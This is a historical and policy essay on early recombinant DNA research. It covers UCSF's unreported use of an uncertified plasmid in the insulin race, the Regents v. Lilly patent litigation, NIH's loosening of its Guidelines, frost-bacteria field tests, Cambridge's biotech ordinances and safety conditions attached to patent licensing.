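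The RAC provisionally approved pBR322 at its meeting of January 15–17, but wanted more data before the director certified it. Boyer phoned his laboratory from Miami with the news, and a colleague there told Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher in Goodman's laboratory who had been in the United States for six months. Ullrich told Rutter that the plasmid was approved and that he planned to use it. Rutter agreed without checking, and Ullrich began cloning the rat insulin gene. Peter Seeburg, another postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

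The trial court in a later patent case established who learned about the mistake, and when. Cook-Deegan reprints its findings.

| Who | When in 1977 they learned of the problem | How |
|---|---|---|
| Ullrich and coworkers | February 4 | At a laboratory meeting |
| Goodman | March 1 | From an NIH official at a conference in Utah |
| Rutter | March 4 | From Goodman |
| Genentech | March 15 | From Goodman, by telephone |
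| DeWitt Stetten, NIH deputy director | By March 19 | From Rutter, by telephone |
| Chair of UCSF's biosafety committee | May | Through rumors from a technician |
| NIH office that administered the rules | September 9 | From a reporter at *Science* |
| The public | September 30 | From the reporter's article |

After February 4 the group made no new clones, but it kept growing and testing the ones it had until at least March 3. UCSF's biosafety committee later wrote that it had "no satisfactory explanation" for this. On March 2 Ullrich confirmed that one clone contained the insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned.

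Rutter then called Stetten. Years later, Rutter testified that the two had conducted the conversation so as "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose." They agreed that the group would destroy the clones, and Ullrich reported destroying them on March 19. NIH certified a different vector, pMB9, on April 18. On May 9, the group submitted a paper to *Science* that described cloning the gene in pMB9. Rutter and Goodman announced the result at a press conference on May 23 without mentioning the breach, and the university applied for a patent on May 27.

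The speed of the second experiment raised suspicions. Ullrich had needed more than six weeks to get from the RAC's approval of pBR322 to a confirmed insulin clone, but the group wrote up the repeat only three weeks after NIH certified pMB9. A second attempt can go faster, so this proved nothing. *DNA Violations*, a Harvard Crimson news report from that autumn, mentioned scientists' questions about the timing and repeated the researchers' statement that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realized their error. In fact, six weeks had passed between the laboratory meeting and the destruction.

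In November 1977 Rutter testified to a Senate subcommittee that commercial interests had not motivated the use of the plasmid and that the patent application was not based on that work. UCSF and NIH both investigated and took no further action.

The breach was probably harmless. Tests available in May 1977 showed that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest systems then in use, and NIH certified it on July 7. Cook-Deegan concludes that the violation began as an honest mistake and posed no real risk, and both judgments seem right. But the group did not have the safety data when it used the plasmid, and the RAC had asked for more data for that reason. An honest mistake in January also does not explain why the group continued after February 4, or account for the silence that followed.

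The scientists' silence about the breach may have mattered more than the experiment. In March 1977 Congress was considering bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, and many people expected one to pass. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, was trying to keep the rules flexible and leave much of the review to the universities. Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach might have wrecked this plan. But if the scientists had reported it promptly and shown that the system could correct small errors, the news might also have reassured people. Instead, the story broke in the autumn, when support for legislation was already weakening.

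### Harvard's delay and Genentech's way around the rules

Gilbert's group at Harvard was slower, possibly in part because it followed the rules, but it also faced other obstacles. The city of Cambridge had banned recombinant DNA research in 1976 and lifted the ban only in early 1977. Gilbert's laboratory was also large, and only a few of its projects bore directly on insulin. To work on human insulin, the group had to meet the P4 requirement and use a laboratory in Britain, where, Yi writes, it was limited to cloning rat genes.

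Harvard also had a compliance scandal. Charles Thomas, a medical school professor who openly called the dangers of recombinant DNA research imaginary, had no signed safety agreement on file at NIH. NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months during an investigation, which concluded that his laboratory had always followed the rules and that the document was missing because of a bureaucratic mix-up. The UCSF group faced milder consequences even though it had broken the rules.

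Genentech responded to the rules by building the human insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human cells. Copying it required P4 containment, mainly because DNA from human cells might carry unknown and dangerous fragments, and Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. He arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, at the City of Hope medical center near Los Angeles, to build the gene. Since they chose every unit of the sequence, it could not contain a hidden virus, and the work fell under much lighter rules.

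Genentech announced in December 1977 that bacteria had made somatostatin, a small human hormone, from a synthetic gene. It announced human insulin in September 1978 and signed a contract with the drug company Eli Lilly. NIH was relaxing the Guidelines that year, so avoiding them would have become less of an advantage.

Riggs recalled that the controversy over recombinant DNA "actually influenced a change in the plan," though it was probably not the only influence. Stern notes that the chemist Har Gobind Khorana had already built an artificial gene, which took 24 postdoctoral researchers nine years, and that a 1976 article on his work had suggested making an insulin gene the same way. Genentech also needed a project it could afford, and it could afford to make a short gene for a small protein.

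The insulin race counts against the idea that commercial pressure simply weakens precautions. Genentech had the strongest need for a patentable product, and it chose a method that removed the hazard the rules were meant to control. It did so to save time, because the rules had made the riskier method slower, and NIH did not need to persuade the company that the hazard was real.

### The patent suit

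In 1990 the University of California sued Lilly, claiming that Lilly's human insulin infringed two of the university's patents. One came from the rat insulin application of May 1977 and the other from a 1979 application on the human gene. Lilly argued that the rat patent was unenforceable because the university had misled the Patent Office about which plasmid its scientists had used.

The trial judge in Indiana agreed in December 1995. He accepted that the first use of pBR322 might have been innocent, but found that the group knowingly broke the rules by continuing after February 4. He also found that Ullrich had destroyed the bacteria but kept the DNA purified from them. Rutter and Goodman testified that they had destroyed the DNA as well, but in March 1977 they had sent each other identically worded registered letters recording a decision to keep it. The judge called these "smoking gun"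 letters and did not believe the testimony.

Some of the evidence about the published paper came from Gilbert, who had run the rival group and testified as an expert witness. He compared the four DNA fragments in the *Science* paper with Ullrich's notebook and other files. Three of them started and stopped at the same points as clones 113, 39 and 310 from the pBR322 work, and the fourth matched other data from that work. Gilbert thought that a repeat experiment might have produced clone 39 again, but not the others. As a former competitor, he was not a disinterested witness, but Ullrich himself agreed that an exact repeat of the fourth fragment was highly unlikely. The judge concluded that the published data and the patent application came from the uncertified plasmid.

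He also found that commercial interests had driven the continued use of the data, contrary to Rutter's Senate testimony. Goodman had contacted Lilly on March 9, 1977, a week after Ullrich confirmed the insulin clone, and met Genentech on March 12. His notes record that Genentech offered money, shares and consulting work. After a call to the company on March 15, he wrote: "Problem that in Boyer plasmid. Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

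The judge held the patent unenforceable. He reasoned that a patent examiner would have wanted to know about the breach, because the university might not have filed first if it had followed the rules that bound its competitors.

The Federal Circuit reversed this in July 1997, in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*. Judge Alan Lourie wrote that a false statement makes a patent unenforceable only if it was material, meaning that a reasonable examiner would have considered it important in deciding whether to grant the patent. The method worked with either plasmid, so naming the wrong one would not have changed the examiner's decision. Breaking the NIH Guidelines was not material either. Lourie called the trial judge's theory about who would have filed first "unfounded speculation." He wrote that pBR322 "appears to have been used," and he decided the case on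 what patent law requires, not on a finding that the group had used pMB9.

The university lost anyway. The rat patent claimed insulin genes from vertebrates in general, including humans, but gave the sequence only for rats. The court held those claims invalid because the application did not adequately describe the other genes. Papers published during the race limited the human patent. Patent examiners had cited the UCSF group's own 1977 paper and a 1978 paper from the Harvard group against it, so the university had narrowed its claims. Lilly's process, which made the insulin precursor attached to a bacterial protein, fell outside the narrower claims.

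The 1997 ruling separated patents from safety more strictly than Burger's opinion had. Burger had said only that courts should not weigh hazards when deciding what can be patented. Under Lourie's reasoning, an applicant could break a federal safety rule to get a result, misstate in the application how the work was done, and keep the patent, as long as the misstatement did not affect patentability. That left punishment to NIH, which had closed its investigation without punishing anyone.

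The suit also led to more openness by forcing the university to hand over notebooks, letters and records of telephone calls that the 1977 investigations had not uncovered. If the patent had not been valuable enough to fight over, the public would probably still believe that the group had destroyed everything and started again.

### Patents, credit or confusion

The breach began in confusion. The difference between "approved" and "certified" was easy to miss, laboratories often learned of decisions by telephone, and NIH's recombinant DNA office described itself as desperately understaffed. The RAC met only quarterly, though the laboratories were competing day by day. Seeburg used the same plasmid, which suggests that Ullrich was not alone in misunderstanding the rules. But some of the confusion may have been willful. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among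 the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules."

Competition for credit explains the hurry at least as well as patents do. Molecular biologists had competed fiercely since the search for the structure of DNA in the early 1950s, long before universities were patenting genes. Patents also did not determine who won the field's highest prizes. Gilbert shared a Nobel Prize in 1980 for a method of reading DNA sequences, while Cohen and Boyer did not receive one for gene splicing, despite their famous patent on it. A postdoctoral researcher like Ullrich needed to publish a discovery before anyone else to get a good job, whatever the university did with the patent rights.

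Another violation, the only one known to have been deliberate from the start, supports this view. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy after telling them he would not. He had resisted outside review at his own university because he wanted to keep his ideas from scientific competitors. Cook-Deegan treats the case as a lesson in how tempting priority and fame can be.

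The evidence that patents and money influenced the UCSF group is stronger for the later stages. The documented talks with companies began on March 9, after the group had finished the experiments it should not have been doing, so they cannot explain why it carried on in February. They can help explain why Goodman wanted to "lay low" in mid-March and why the patent application named the wrong plasmid. The inventors were entitled to half of the university's net income from the patent. David Martin, who chaired the biosafety committee, complained in 1977 that "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab has tainted interpersonal relations."

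The motives are hard to separate even here. The scientists would have had good reason to keep quiet without a patent, because by confessing they might have lost their grants, their paper in *Science* and their claim to be first, and brought on the legislation that most of their colleagues feared. A reasonable reading is that confusion caused the breach, rivalry kept it going, and the patent added to the reasons for hiding it.

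### What the case says about eligibility

These events came before the Chakrabarty ruling and the Bayh-Dole Act, so they are a baseline rather than evidence of what the expansion of patent eligibility did. Commercial secrecy, a contested patent and an unreported violation were all part of recombinant DNA research before 1980, so finding the same things afterward doesn't establish that the changes in the law caused them.

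Scientists did have some prospect of patenting living things at the time. *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* notes that the Cohen-Boyer application covered both the method and the organisms made with it, and that the future of the new companies remained uncertain. In March 1975 the Patent Office indicated that it would allow most of the method claims but not the product claims. Yi thinks this encouraged Boyer to found Genentech a year later. If so, an expected method patent was enough to attract him, even without a patent on an organism.

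The first claim of the rat insulin patent covered a molecule, a plasmid carrying the insulin gene. Other claims covered bacteria containing the gene, and these depended on courts accepting patents on living things. If the Supreme Court had ruled against Chakrabarty, the university would have lost the claims to the bacteria but could still have sought the plasmid claim. Its scientists would have had nearly the same reasons to file early and keep the breach secret.

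## National competition as an argument for lighter biotechnology rules

In the spring of 1977, while the UCSF group was keeping quiet about its cloning experiment, Congress seemed about to regulate recombinant DNA research by law. It never did, and NIH loosened its own rules instead. By the mid-1980s, federal officials were defending light regulation partly as a way to stay ahead of Japan and Europe. Patents could have contributed to the lighter rules without changing laboratory practice, because a company with more to gain from a technology has more reason to lobby over its regulation. But scientists were also learning that the hazards were smaller than they had feared.

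### The bills of 1977 and 1978

Two bills were before Congress in March 1977. By Cook-Deegan's count, fourteen more followed over the next few years, and none of them passed. The best known was a Senate bill sponsored by Edward Kennedy. Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that it would have set up an 11-member national commission with a majority of non-biologists. Many researchers had asked Congress that spring for a law with uniform rules for universities and industry, but they opposed this bill.

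By then the scientists who had raised the alarm were changing their minds. *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a 1977 article in *Reason* magazine, describes a letter that microbiologist Roy Curtiss sent the NIH director in April, setting out evidence for weaker rules. Curtiss had taken the hazards seriously enough to build a crippled strain of *E. coli* for this kind of research. In June, 137 scientists at a research conference signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill.

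Universities lobbied too. Harvard wanted a federal law that would override local rules such as those in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where its biologists worked. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, the university withdrew its support from a House bill when an amendment weakened the override. A committee chairman then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement.

The opponents argued mainly that they had overstated the hazards and that a new bureaucracy would hinder research. Foreign competition was a minor theme at most. The universities worried about local governments and about losing time to other laboratories.

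### How NIH loosened the Guidelines

In December 1978, in its first major revision of the 1976 Guidelines, NIH lowered the containment required for many experiments, exempted others, and shifted the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions. The original Guidelines had prohibited the release of engineered organisms outdoors, but NIH could now approve releases case by case. In January 1980 it allowed most experiments using K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, at the lowest level of containment.

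Some of Asilomar's organizers wanted to go further. In 1981 one of them, the MIT virologist David Baltimore, proposed making the Guidelines voluntary. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the RAC, describes proposals to abolish the committee as well in his foreword to Fredrickson's 2001 memoir. Fredrickson, who was still NIH director, and the RAC's chairman, the former congressman Ray Thornton, preferred to keep the committee and relax the rules. The Guidelines remained binding on federally funded researchers, and NIH cut them back again in April 1982.

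### New evidence or outside pressure

Fredrickson, Berg and most of the scientists involved held that the rules changed because the evidence had changed. In June 1977, specialists in intestinal infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that nobody could turn K-12 into an epidemic strain by inserting foreign DNA. In January 1978, virologists at Ascot, England, judged that copying viral genes in K-12 was less dangerous than handling the viruses themselves. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, NIH put the Ascot recommendations into the December 1978 revision with few changes.

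Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH also ran a direct experiment. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice, into K-12 bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. This was good evidence, but the results were published in March 1979, after the first major revision. That revision therefore rested mostly on expert judgment, while the 1980 revision also had experimental support.

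Other writers put more weight on commercial and political pressure, chiefly the historian Susan Wright and Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the citizens' board that reviewed the research in Cambridge. The experts who judged the hazards often wanted to do the experiments. Yi reports that Curtiss himself warned at a public hearing in 1976 that people might see researchers as having a vested interest in the rules. Wright also objected that scientists and officials cited the Falmouth conclusion, which dealt with epidemics, as if it had settled other questions, such as the risk to laboratory workers.

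Wright also compares the United States with Britain, where the committee that oversaw the research included trade union representatives of laboratory workers. From 1976 to 1978 the two countries' policies differed, although their scientists had access to the same evidence, which suggests that the committee's membership mattered. After 1978, as worries about international competition grew, Britain loosened its rules as well. Either commercial worries or new evidence could explain this convergence, because both spread easily between the two countries.

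The dates don't settle whether commercial pressure or scientific advice led NIH to relax its rules. Drug companies were asking for changes by November 1976, before any of the risk meetings, but the rules hardly changed until the scientific advice did. If pressure alone had been responsible, NIH would probably have dropped the Guidelines in 1981 or 1982, when some of the most respected people in the field wanted it to and a new administration favored deregulation. The RAC also kept reviewing experiments on people and outdoor releases case by case, and the K-12 evidence had little bearing on either.

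The evidence about K-12 had no bearing, though, on whether the rules should bind companies as well as universities. Lobbying by people who wanted no statute is a better explanation than the mouse experiment for why Congress left companies out. The absence of harm is also less reassuring for industrial workers than for the public. A federal working group recommended medical surveillance of workers as a backup to containment, but the workplace safety agency had not acted on the recommendation by 1984.

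Patent eligibility could not have caused much of this loosening of the rules. The first revision came before the Chakrabarty ruling, and the scientists who did most of the early lobbying had other reasons to want weaker rules. The 1982 revision came after the ruling but continued an existing trend.

### Voluntary compliance and closed meetings

Companies without federal money had no legal duty to follow the Guidelines, so in January 1980 NIH added a procedure for following them voluntarily. A company could submit its plans for large-scale production to the RAC, as Genentech and Eli Lilly did. It could mark information as a trade secret, and disclosing trade secrets was a crime for federal employees. It could also ask in advance whether NIH would have to release a document under the Freedom of Information Act, and take the document back if so.

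The arrangement gave the government some view of what companies were doing, but it also made the RAC less open. Walters writes that the committee had met in public from the start and published large volumes of its material. Now its members had to decide when to exclude the public.

Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who opposed genetic engineering, challenged this in court. *Watch on human experiments* (Budiansky, 1984) reported that the RAC had planned a closed session on a company's proposal to release engineered bacteria outdoors. An appeals court ordered the committee not to discuss the proposal until it had given proper public notice and explained why any part of the discussion should be closed. The ruling was about procedure, so it left the confidentiality terms intact.

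Companies seem to have complied, but the evidence is weak. Congressional analysts wrote in 1984 that industry saw compliance as in its interest and that there was "no publicized evidence of noncompliance." However, companies chose what to submit, and much of it stayed confidential. The UCSF breach had become public only because a reporter heard about it.

### Measuring American rules against Japan's

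Those analysts worked for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress. At the request of a House committee, they compared the United States with Japan, West Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland. In *Commercial Biotechnology* (1984), they warned that Japan and other countries were investing heavily and that American leadership was not assured. OTA listed intellectual property law and safety regulation together among the policies Congress could change to improve the country's position, whereas Burger had treated patents and hazards in 1980 as separate matters for separate branches of government.

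The report's chapter on safety rules, *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*, said that countries with the "least restrictions and uncertainties" would have an international competitive advantage. But it found that American recombinant DNA rules were the least restrictive of the six countries', with more than 85% of the work taking place at the lowest containment levels.

Japan's rules were the strictest. A Japanese company needed government permission to grow more than 20 liters of engineered cells, and only six had obtained it. Japan also limited the host organisms that researchers could use so tightly that OTA thought the limits might block commercially promising work. Lax rules for recombinant DNA therefore did not explain the competitive threat from Japan. Japan was expected to loosen its restrictions on large-scale work soon, which is consistent with each country watching the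 others.

The United States did have a disadvantage in drug approval, which took more time and money there than in any of the other countries except Japan. It also banned the export of drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved. OTA suggested lifting the ban, and in 1986 Congress allowed some exports of unapproved drugs to 21 listed countries.

The analysts acknowledged a serious gap in their method, which left out the harm that regulation prevents because the data were mostly unavailable. A comparison that counts only the costs of rules will nearly always favor fewer rules. OTA's concern about uncertainty has held up better, because companies also lose time when nobody can tell them which rules apply.

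### The frost bacteria

The rules for outdoor release were uncertain in this way. Common leaf bacteria such as *Pseudomonas syringae* make a protein on which ice crystals form, so plants carrying them suffer frost damage at higher temperatures. Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist at the University of California, Berkeley, removed the gene for the protein and wanted to spray the altered bacteria on crops. NIH approved his field test in 1983. Rifkin sued, arguing that NIH had not properly studied the environmental effects, and Judge John Sirica halted the release in May 1984, according to EBSCO's account.

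The order affected research that needed NIH's approval. Advanced Genetic Sciences (AGS), an Oakland company that had funded some of Lindow's work, was planning almost the same experiment with its own money. It sought approval from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulated the bacteria as a pesticide. The EPA (1985) granted the permits in November 1985. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that rumors of approval had doubled the company's share price to about $4 in the weeks before.

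AGS had already tested the bacteria outdoors. In February 1985 its researchers injected them into trees on the roof of the company's building to get evidence for the permit application that the bacteria did not harm plants. The company did not notify the EPA beforehand, and its application did not mention that one tree had developed a canker. John Bedbrook, the research director, told a House subcommittee that the researchers had thought the trees would contain the bacteria. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Should Have Been Notified of Bacteria Test, Official Admits* (1986) quotes him as saying, "With hindsight we should have asked." The EPA replied that bacteria could leak out with the sap and that insects could carry them away, according to *Genetic Releases Fuel Controversy* (1986) in Synapse, the UCSF campus newspaper.

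In March 1986 the EPA accused AGS of having "knowingly falsified" the application, proposed $20,000 in fines and suspended the permit until the company repeated the tree test indoors. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sends biotech industry a warning to obey federal rules* quoted the company's finance chief promising stricter controls in future experiments. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests*, from early 1988, gives the fine as $13,000, so the EPA seems to have reduced it.

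The rooftop test resembles the UCSF breach. An EPA official said there was no evidence of danger to people or the environment, and the researchers had an innocent explanation for how it started. In both cases, the people involved did not tell the authorities something that could have hurt their own interests. But NIH had punished nobody at UCSF, while the EPA withdrew a permit that the company needed to have a product. The lost time was a much larger penalty than the small fine, and it gave other companies a reason to call the EPA first.

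AGS's president, Joseph Bouckaert, answered with the competition argument, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that the research would go ahead "if not in this country then in Europe or Latin America." The European part of this threat was not very credible. OTA had found that the other countries it studied generally prohibited releases unless the authorities made an exception, and that the United States was the furthest along in working out how to regulate them.

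Local opposition delayed AGS as well. The company had not consulted officials in Monterey County, where it planned to spray a strawberry patch, and the county banned the test. AGS sprayed 2,400 strawberry plants at Brentwood, in another county, in April 1987. Bruce Mackler, a lawyer for a biotechnology trade group, said afterward that because of the delays, "We've fallen behind" as a country. Others in the industry blamed that October's stock market crash for most of the fall in investment. To avoid similar delays, Crop Genetics International, a Maryland company seeking approval for its own field test, hired a former head of the EPA as an adviser, asked the agencies to help design the experiment, and held town meetings.

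### The Coordinated Framework

In the spring of 1984, while Lindow's case was in court, the White House set up a working group on biotechnology regulation. The result was the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), which is still the basis of American policy. The office wrote that the group had wanted to protect health and the environment without "impeding the growth of an infant industry." It also wanted other countries to harmonize their rules, so that safety regulation would not become a barrier to trade.

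In *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on the Coordinated Framework*, the president's spokesman, Speakes (1986), attributed American leadership in biotechnology to government-sponsored research, private enterprise and "an appropriate regulatory climate." He said the policy would "promote increased competitiveness internationally."

Under the framework, the FDA, the EPA and the Department of Agriculture would use their existing statutes and regulate a product according to its use, as they did with products made by older methods. Officials excluded some engineered organisms from the definitions that led to review, such as those whose added DNA only controlled other genes and did not code for a protein. But the agencies added requirements for some microbial products, and the EPA kept the power to review engineered microbes before their release, so a company repeating the rooftop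 test would still have had to ask for permission.

The industry liked the guidelines. The Christian Science Monitor's *Biotech companies 'flash a thumbs-up' on US guidelines* reported that companies facing "fierce international competition" had complained about overlapping laws and wanted the government to clarify them. Rifkin called the policy "industry guidelines, rubber stamped by the Reagan administration" and sued to block it. David Kingsbury, who led the working group, denied that industry had any direct input and said many scientists thought the rules were too strict.

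Competitiveness was therefore an openly stated, official reason for the framework. It is harder to know whether the rules would have been tighter without it, because many scientists believed that gene splicing was no more dangerous in itself than older ways of altering organisms, and this belief leads to much the same policy. The competition argument probably mattered most in ruling out a new statute, which would have taken years and left companies unsure of their position in the meantime.

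### What happened in Cambridge

Cambridge kept its biotechnology companies despite adopting strict rules, which is evidence against the claim that such rules drive an industry away. During the city's temporary ban on recombinant DNA research, the council appointed a board of residents to study the hazards. The resulting ordinance, passed in 1977, banned P4 research, required laboratories to follow the NIH Guidelines strictly, and added further restrictions and health monitoring. It applied to everyone in the city, regardless of who funded the work. David Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city was forbidding experiments that NIH allowed.

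*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) uses company and city records to explain why firms came to Cambridge anyway. Biogen, which Gilbert had helped found, was looking for an American laboratory site in 1980. One of its investors warned about the Cambridge rules and suggested neighboring cities, but the company's scientific advisers wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT. Officials in Malden were also uneasy about the work, and Biogen found no suitable site in Somerville. A Biogen executive wrote that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought," while the surrounding communities were uncertain.

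By then the ordinance had nearly lapsed. The oversight committee was short of members, and the council had accidentally repealed the rules in 1978. Biogen helped the city revive them and extend them to industrial production. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but refused to apply for a new permit every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building that the city could then have shut down. The council passed the revised ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one.

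The Genetics Institute, founded by the Harvard biochemist Mark Ptashne, first chose a site in Somerville, which had no recombinant DNA rules. About 200 residents came to a public meeting, the city began to consider a ban, and the company left. It met similar opposition in Boston, which wrote an ordinance while the company was trying to move in. The company settled in Cambridge in 1982.

The rules also stayed in place after an accident. In June 1982, while Biogen was negotiating for a much larger production plant, one of its technicians poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. Biogen's president took water samples from the sewers, and the plant still opened the following year, partly because the city had come to want the money. A 1980 state law had limited property taxes, and Alfred Vellucci, the former mayor who had led the campaign against Harvard's laboratory, privately told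 the Genetics Institute's chief executive that he would "roast" him in public but wanted the company in the city.

Companies also used the ordinance when they needed to borrow. Banks were reluctant to lend to firms without income and treated public opposition as a risk to construction projects. Lenders and landlords asked the city for proof that a firm had its approvals. In the early 1990s the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, an industry group, was offering other towns a model ordinance based on Cambridge's. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had recombinant DNA rules, and the region had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

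Scheffler's evidence that companies valued settled rules is strong because it comes from their own correspondence, but it doesn't show that the rules created the cluster. Biogen came mainly for the universities, and a 1990 survey found that two-thirds of companies still worried about local regulation. The industry also grew quickly around San Francisco, where Genentech chose an industrial suburb partly to avoid public demands for regulation. The two regions suggest that the strictness of safety rules mattered less to early biotechnology companies than access to scientists and some assurance that the rules would not change after they had built. The companies also helped shape the rules. The industry's model ordinance gave the local board of health the power to approve and monitor laboratories, so a company would not have to face a public hearing.

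## Safety conditions written into patent licenses

Unlike Cambridge, which could impose its safety rules on every laboratory in the city, NIH could impose the Guidelines only on recipients of its funding. After the bills of 1977 and 1978 failed, no federal law required other companies to follow the Guidelines. Patents offered another way to reach those companies, because a patent owner can require licensees to follow safety rules. If a whole industry needs a patented method, the patent owner can in principle set terms for the whole industry. Patents could have made people more careful in this way, and federal officials tried to use them for this purpose in the late 1970s.

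### Stanford's licensing plan

In *Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing and the Cohen/Boyer Cloning Patents*, Niels Reimers (1998), Stanford's licensing manager, recalled telling Stanley Cohen that a license could require companies to follow safety guidelines. This was one of the arguments he used to persuade Cohen to allow a patent on gene splicing. They spoke in the spring of 1974, two years before NIH issued any guidelines. Reimers was recalling the conversation 23 years later and may have included an argument that came later.

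Reimers (1976) was less certain of the idea in a confidential draft, *Licensing Plan*. He reasoned that licensing might discourage some hazardous commercial research, because a company would be unwise to spend heavily on a product without being sure of the rights to sell it. But he thought Stanford could not "legislate morality" through a contract, stop a licensee from doing research in a hazardous area, or prevent an accidental release. He proposed asking each company, before it received a license, to state that it understood the hazards and would take appropriate precautions.

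The draft also discussed what he called the public relations hazard. If somebody released a dangerous microbe, people might blame the universities for profiting from the technology, even if their licensing had nothing to do with the accident. A safety clause would therefore help protect Stanford's reputation. That isn't a reason to dismiss the clause, but a university that mainly wants to be seen asking for precautions has less reason to check whether its licensees take them.

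In June 1976 Stanford asked NIH to review its policy on patents for recombinant DNA inventions. Stanford already had the right to file under its institutional patent agreement, but it wanted a formal opinion because of the public interest in the research.

### The Commerce Department's order

During NIH's review, someone it consulted suggested that the Patent Office examine recombinant DNA applications faster, as it already did for environmental inventions. NIH passed on the suggestion, and on January 13, 1977, the Commerce Department, which ran the Patent Office, published an order adopting it. To qualify for faster examination, applicants who were doing recombinant DNA experiments had to state that they were following the NIH Guidelines.

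The Department of Commerce's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* (1977) explained that the government could not order companies to follow the containment rules, but it could ask them to do so in return for faster processing of their patent applications. Examiners would apply the same standards, and a patent could issue up to six months sooner. The offer was open to foreign inventors, who filed more than half of the high-technology applications in the United States, so it might also spread the rules abroad.

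The Guidelines required researchers to tell the government about experiments before starting them, but the order let applicants depart from the Guidelines where following them would mean disclosing proprietary information or losing patent rights. The law did not adequately protect this information from release to competitors. Release would legally be much like publication, so an inventor would lose most foreign patent rights and have only a year to file in the United States. The department thought almost no inventor would give up foreign rights to save six months, and it worried that a researcher with only a year to finish might rush the experiments.

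Patents and the safety rules conflicted because NIH wanted to know about experiments in advance, while inventors had good reason to tell nobody before filing for a patent. The exception allowed a company to maintain containment but withhold the notice that let outsiders check on it.

Some critics thought the order excused companies from the Guidelines. The Department of Commerce replied that companies had never had a legal duty to follow them. But members of Congress had complained, and the health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the commerce secretary, Juanita Kreps, to withdraw the order. The two announced its suspension on February 24, and the formal notice followed on March 9. According to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Suspends Accelerated Processing of Patents on DNA Research Inventions* (1977), the Patent Office would still give priority to laboratory equipment that made the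 research safer.

Bremmer (1977), patent counsel for the foundation that managed the University of Wisconsin's inventions, had protested when he heard that Califano wanted the order withdrawn. He argued that the order in effect extended the Guidelines to private industry and led to earlier disclosure. The foundation stood to gain from faster patents, but federal officials outside the patent business largely agreed with him. On March 29 most members of the interagency committee on recombinant DNA, which Fredrickson chaired, favored bringing the order back. They reasoned that the order changed only the speed of examination, gave companies a motive to comply while Congress considered a law, and encouraged precautions in countries without comparable rules. Califano took no action because he was waiting for legislation.

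The safety part of the order lasted much longer. The USPTO's *Accelerated Examination*, a web page archived in 2009, still lists recombinant DNA among the grounds for special treatment. The examiners' manual limited that ground to inventions related to the safety of recombinant DNA research.

The full order would probably have had a modest effect. A patent's term then ran from the date of grant, so a company whose product was years from sale could gain from a slow examination. Reimers said Stanford's long struggle with the Patent Office was, in a sense, an advantage for this reason. The order also relied on the applicant's own statement, and the department described no inspections to verify it.

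Betsy Ancker-Johnson, the official who had approved the order, cared a great deal about protecting commercial information and feared that a new safety law would expose private research to disclosure. She told a House subcommittee that March about an English policeman who died in 1941 when his doctors ran out of penicillin, and blamed years of delay on Alexander Fleming's decision not to patent his discovery. In *Statement by Dr. Betsy Ancker-Johnson* (1977), she argued that recombinant DNA research would always carry some risk, and that it made little sense to accept that risk unless patents or the government brought the benefits to market.

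### How NIH decided

Fredrickson wrote to scientists, drug companies, lawyers and others in September 1976 to ask whether recombinant DNA inventions needed special treatment. The National Institutes of Health's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed under DHEW Support* (1977) sets out the options and the replies.

| Option | Response |
|---|---|
| Exclude recombinant DNA inventions from the institutional patent agreements | Nobody favored it |
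| Let universities file patents, but require them to give the rights to the public | Nobody favored it |
| Have universities transfer the inventions to the health department, which would license them or give them to the public | Some support, including four members of the RAC |
| Let universities keep the inventions, but require the department to approve licenses, with the Guidelines as a possible condition | General support for a safety condition; reservations from industry and from people who had attended NIH's public hearing |

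Most companies were willing to accept the Guidelines as a condition of a license, though they thought that NIH would have to adapt the rules to industry and that the arrangement could only be temporary. Many people who had attended NIH's February 1976 hearing wanted a government agency to regulate the research directly. One pointed out that universities had no means of monitoring their licensees. Another thought universities should enforce the Guidelines anyway, because the government had not taken the main role in other patent matters.

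Fredrickson had also asked whether patents would delay the release of safety findings. The RAC's members did not expect undue delay, and several people from industry said that without patents companies would rely on trade secrets. NIH also forwarded to the Patent Office a suggestion to waive foreign patent rights in an emergency so that researchers could publish a safety finding at once.

The research exemption in US patent law is very narrow, so a patent owner's power extended further than NIH thought. The analysis described research use of a patented invention as open to anyone without infringement. If that had been right, it would have undermined the whole plan, because a company could have done all its laboratory work without a license, and no license condition would have applied until it started making a product.

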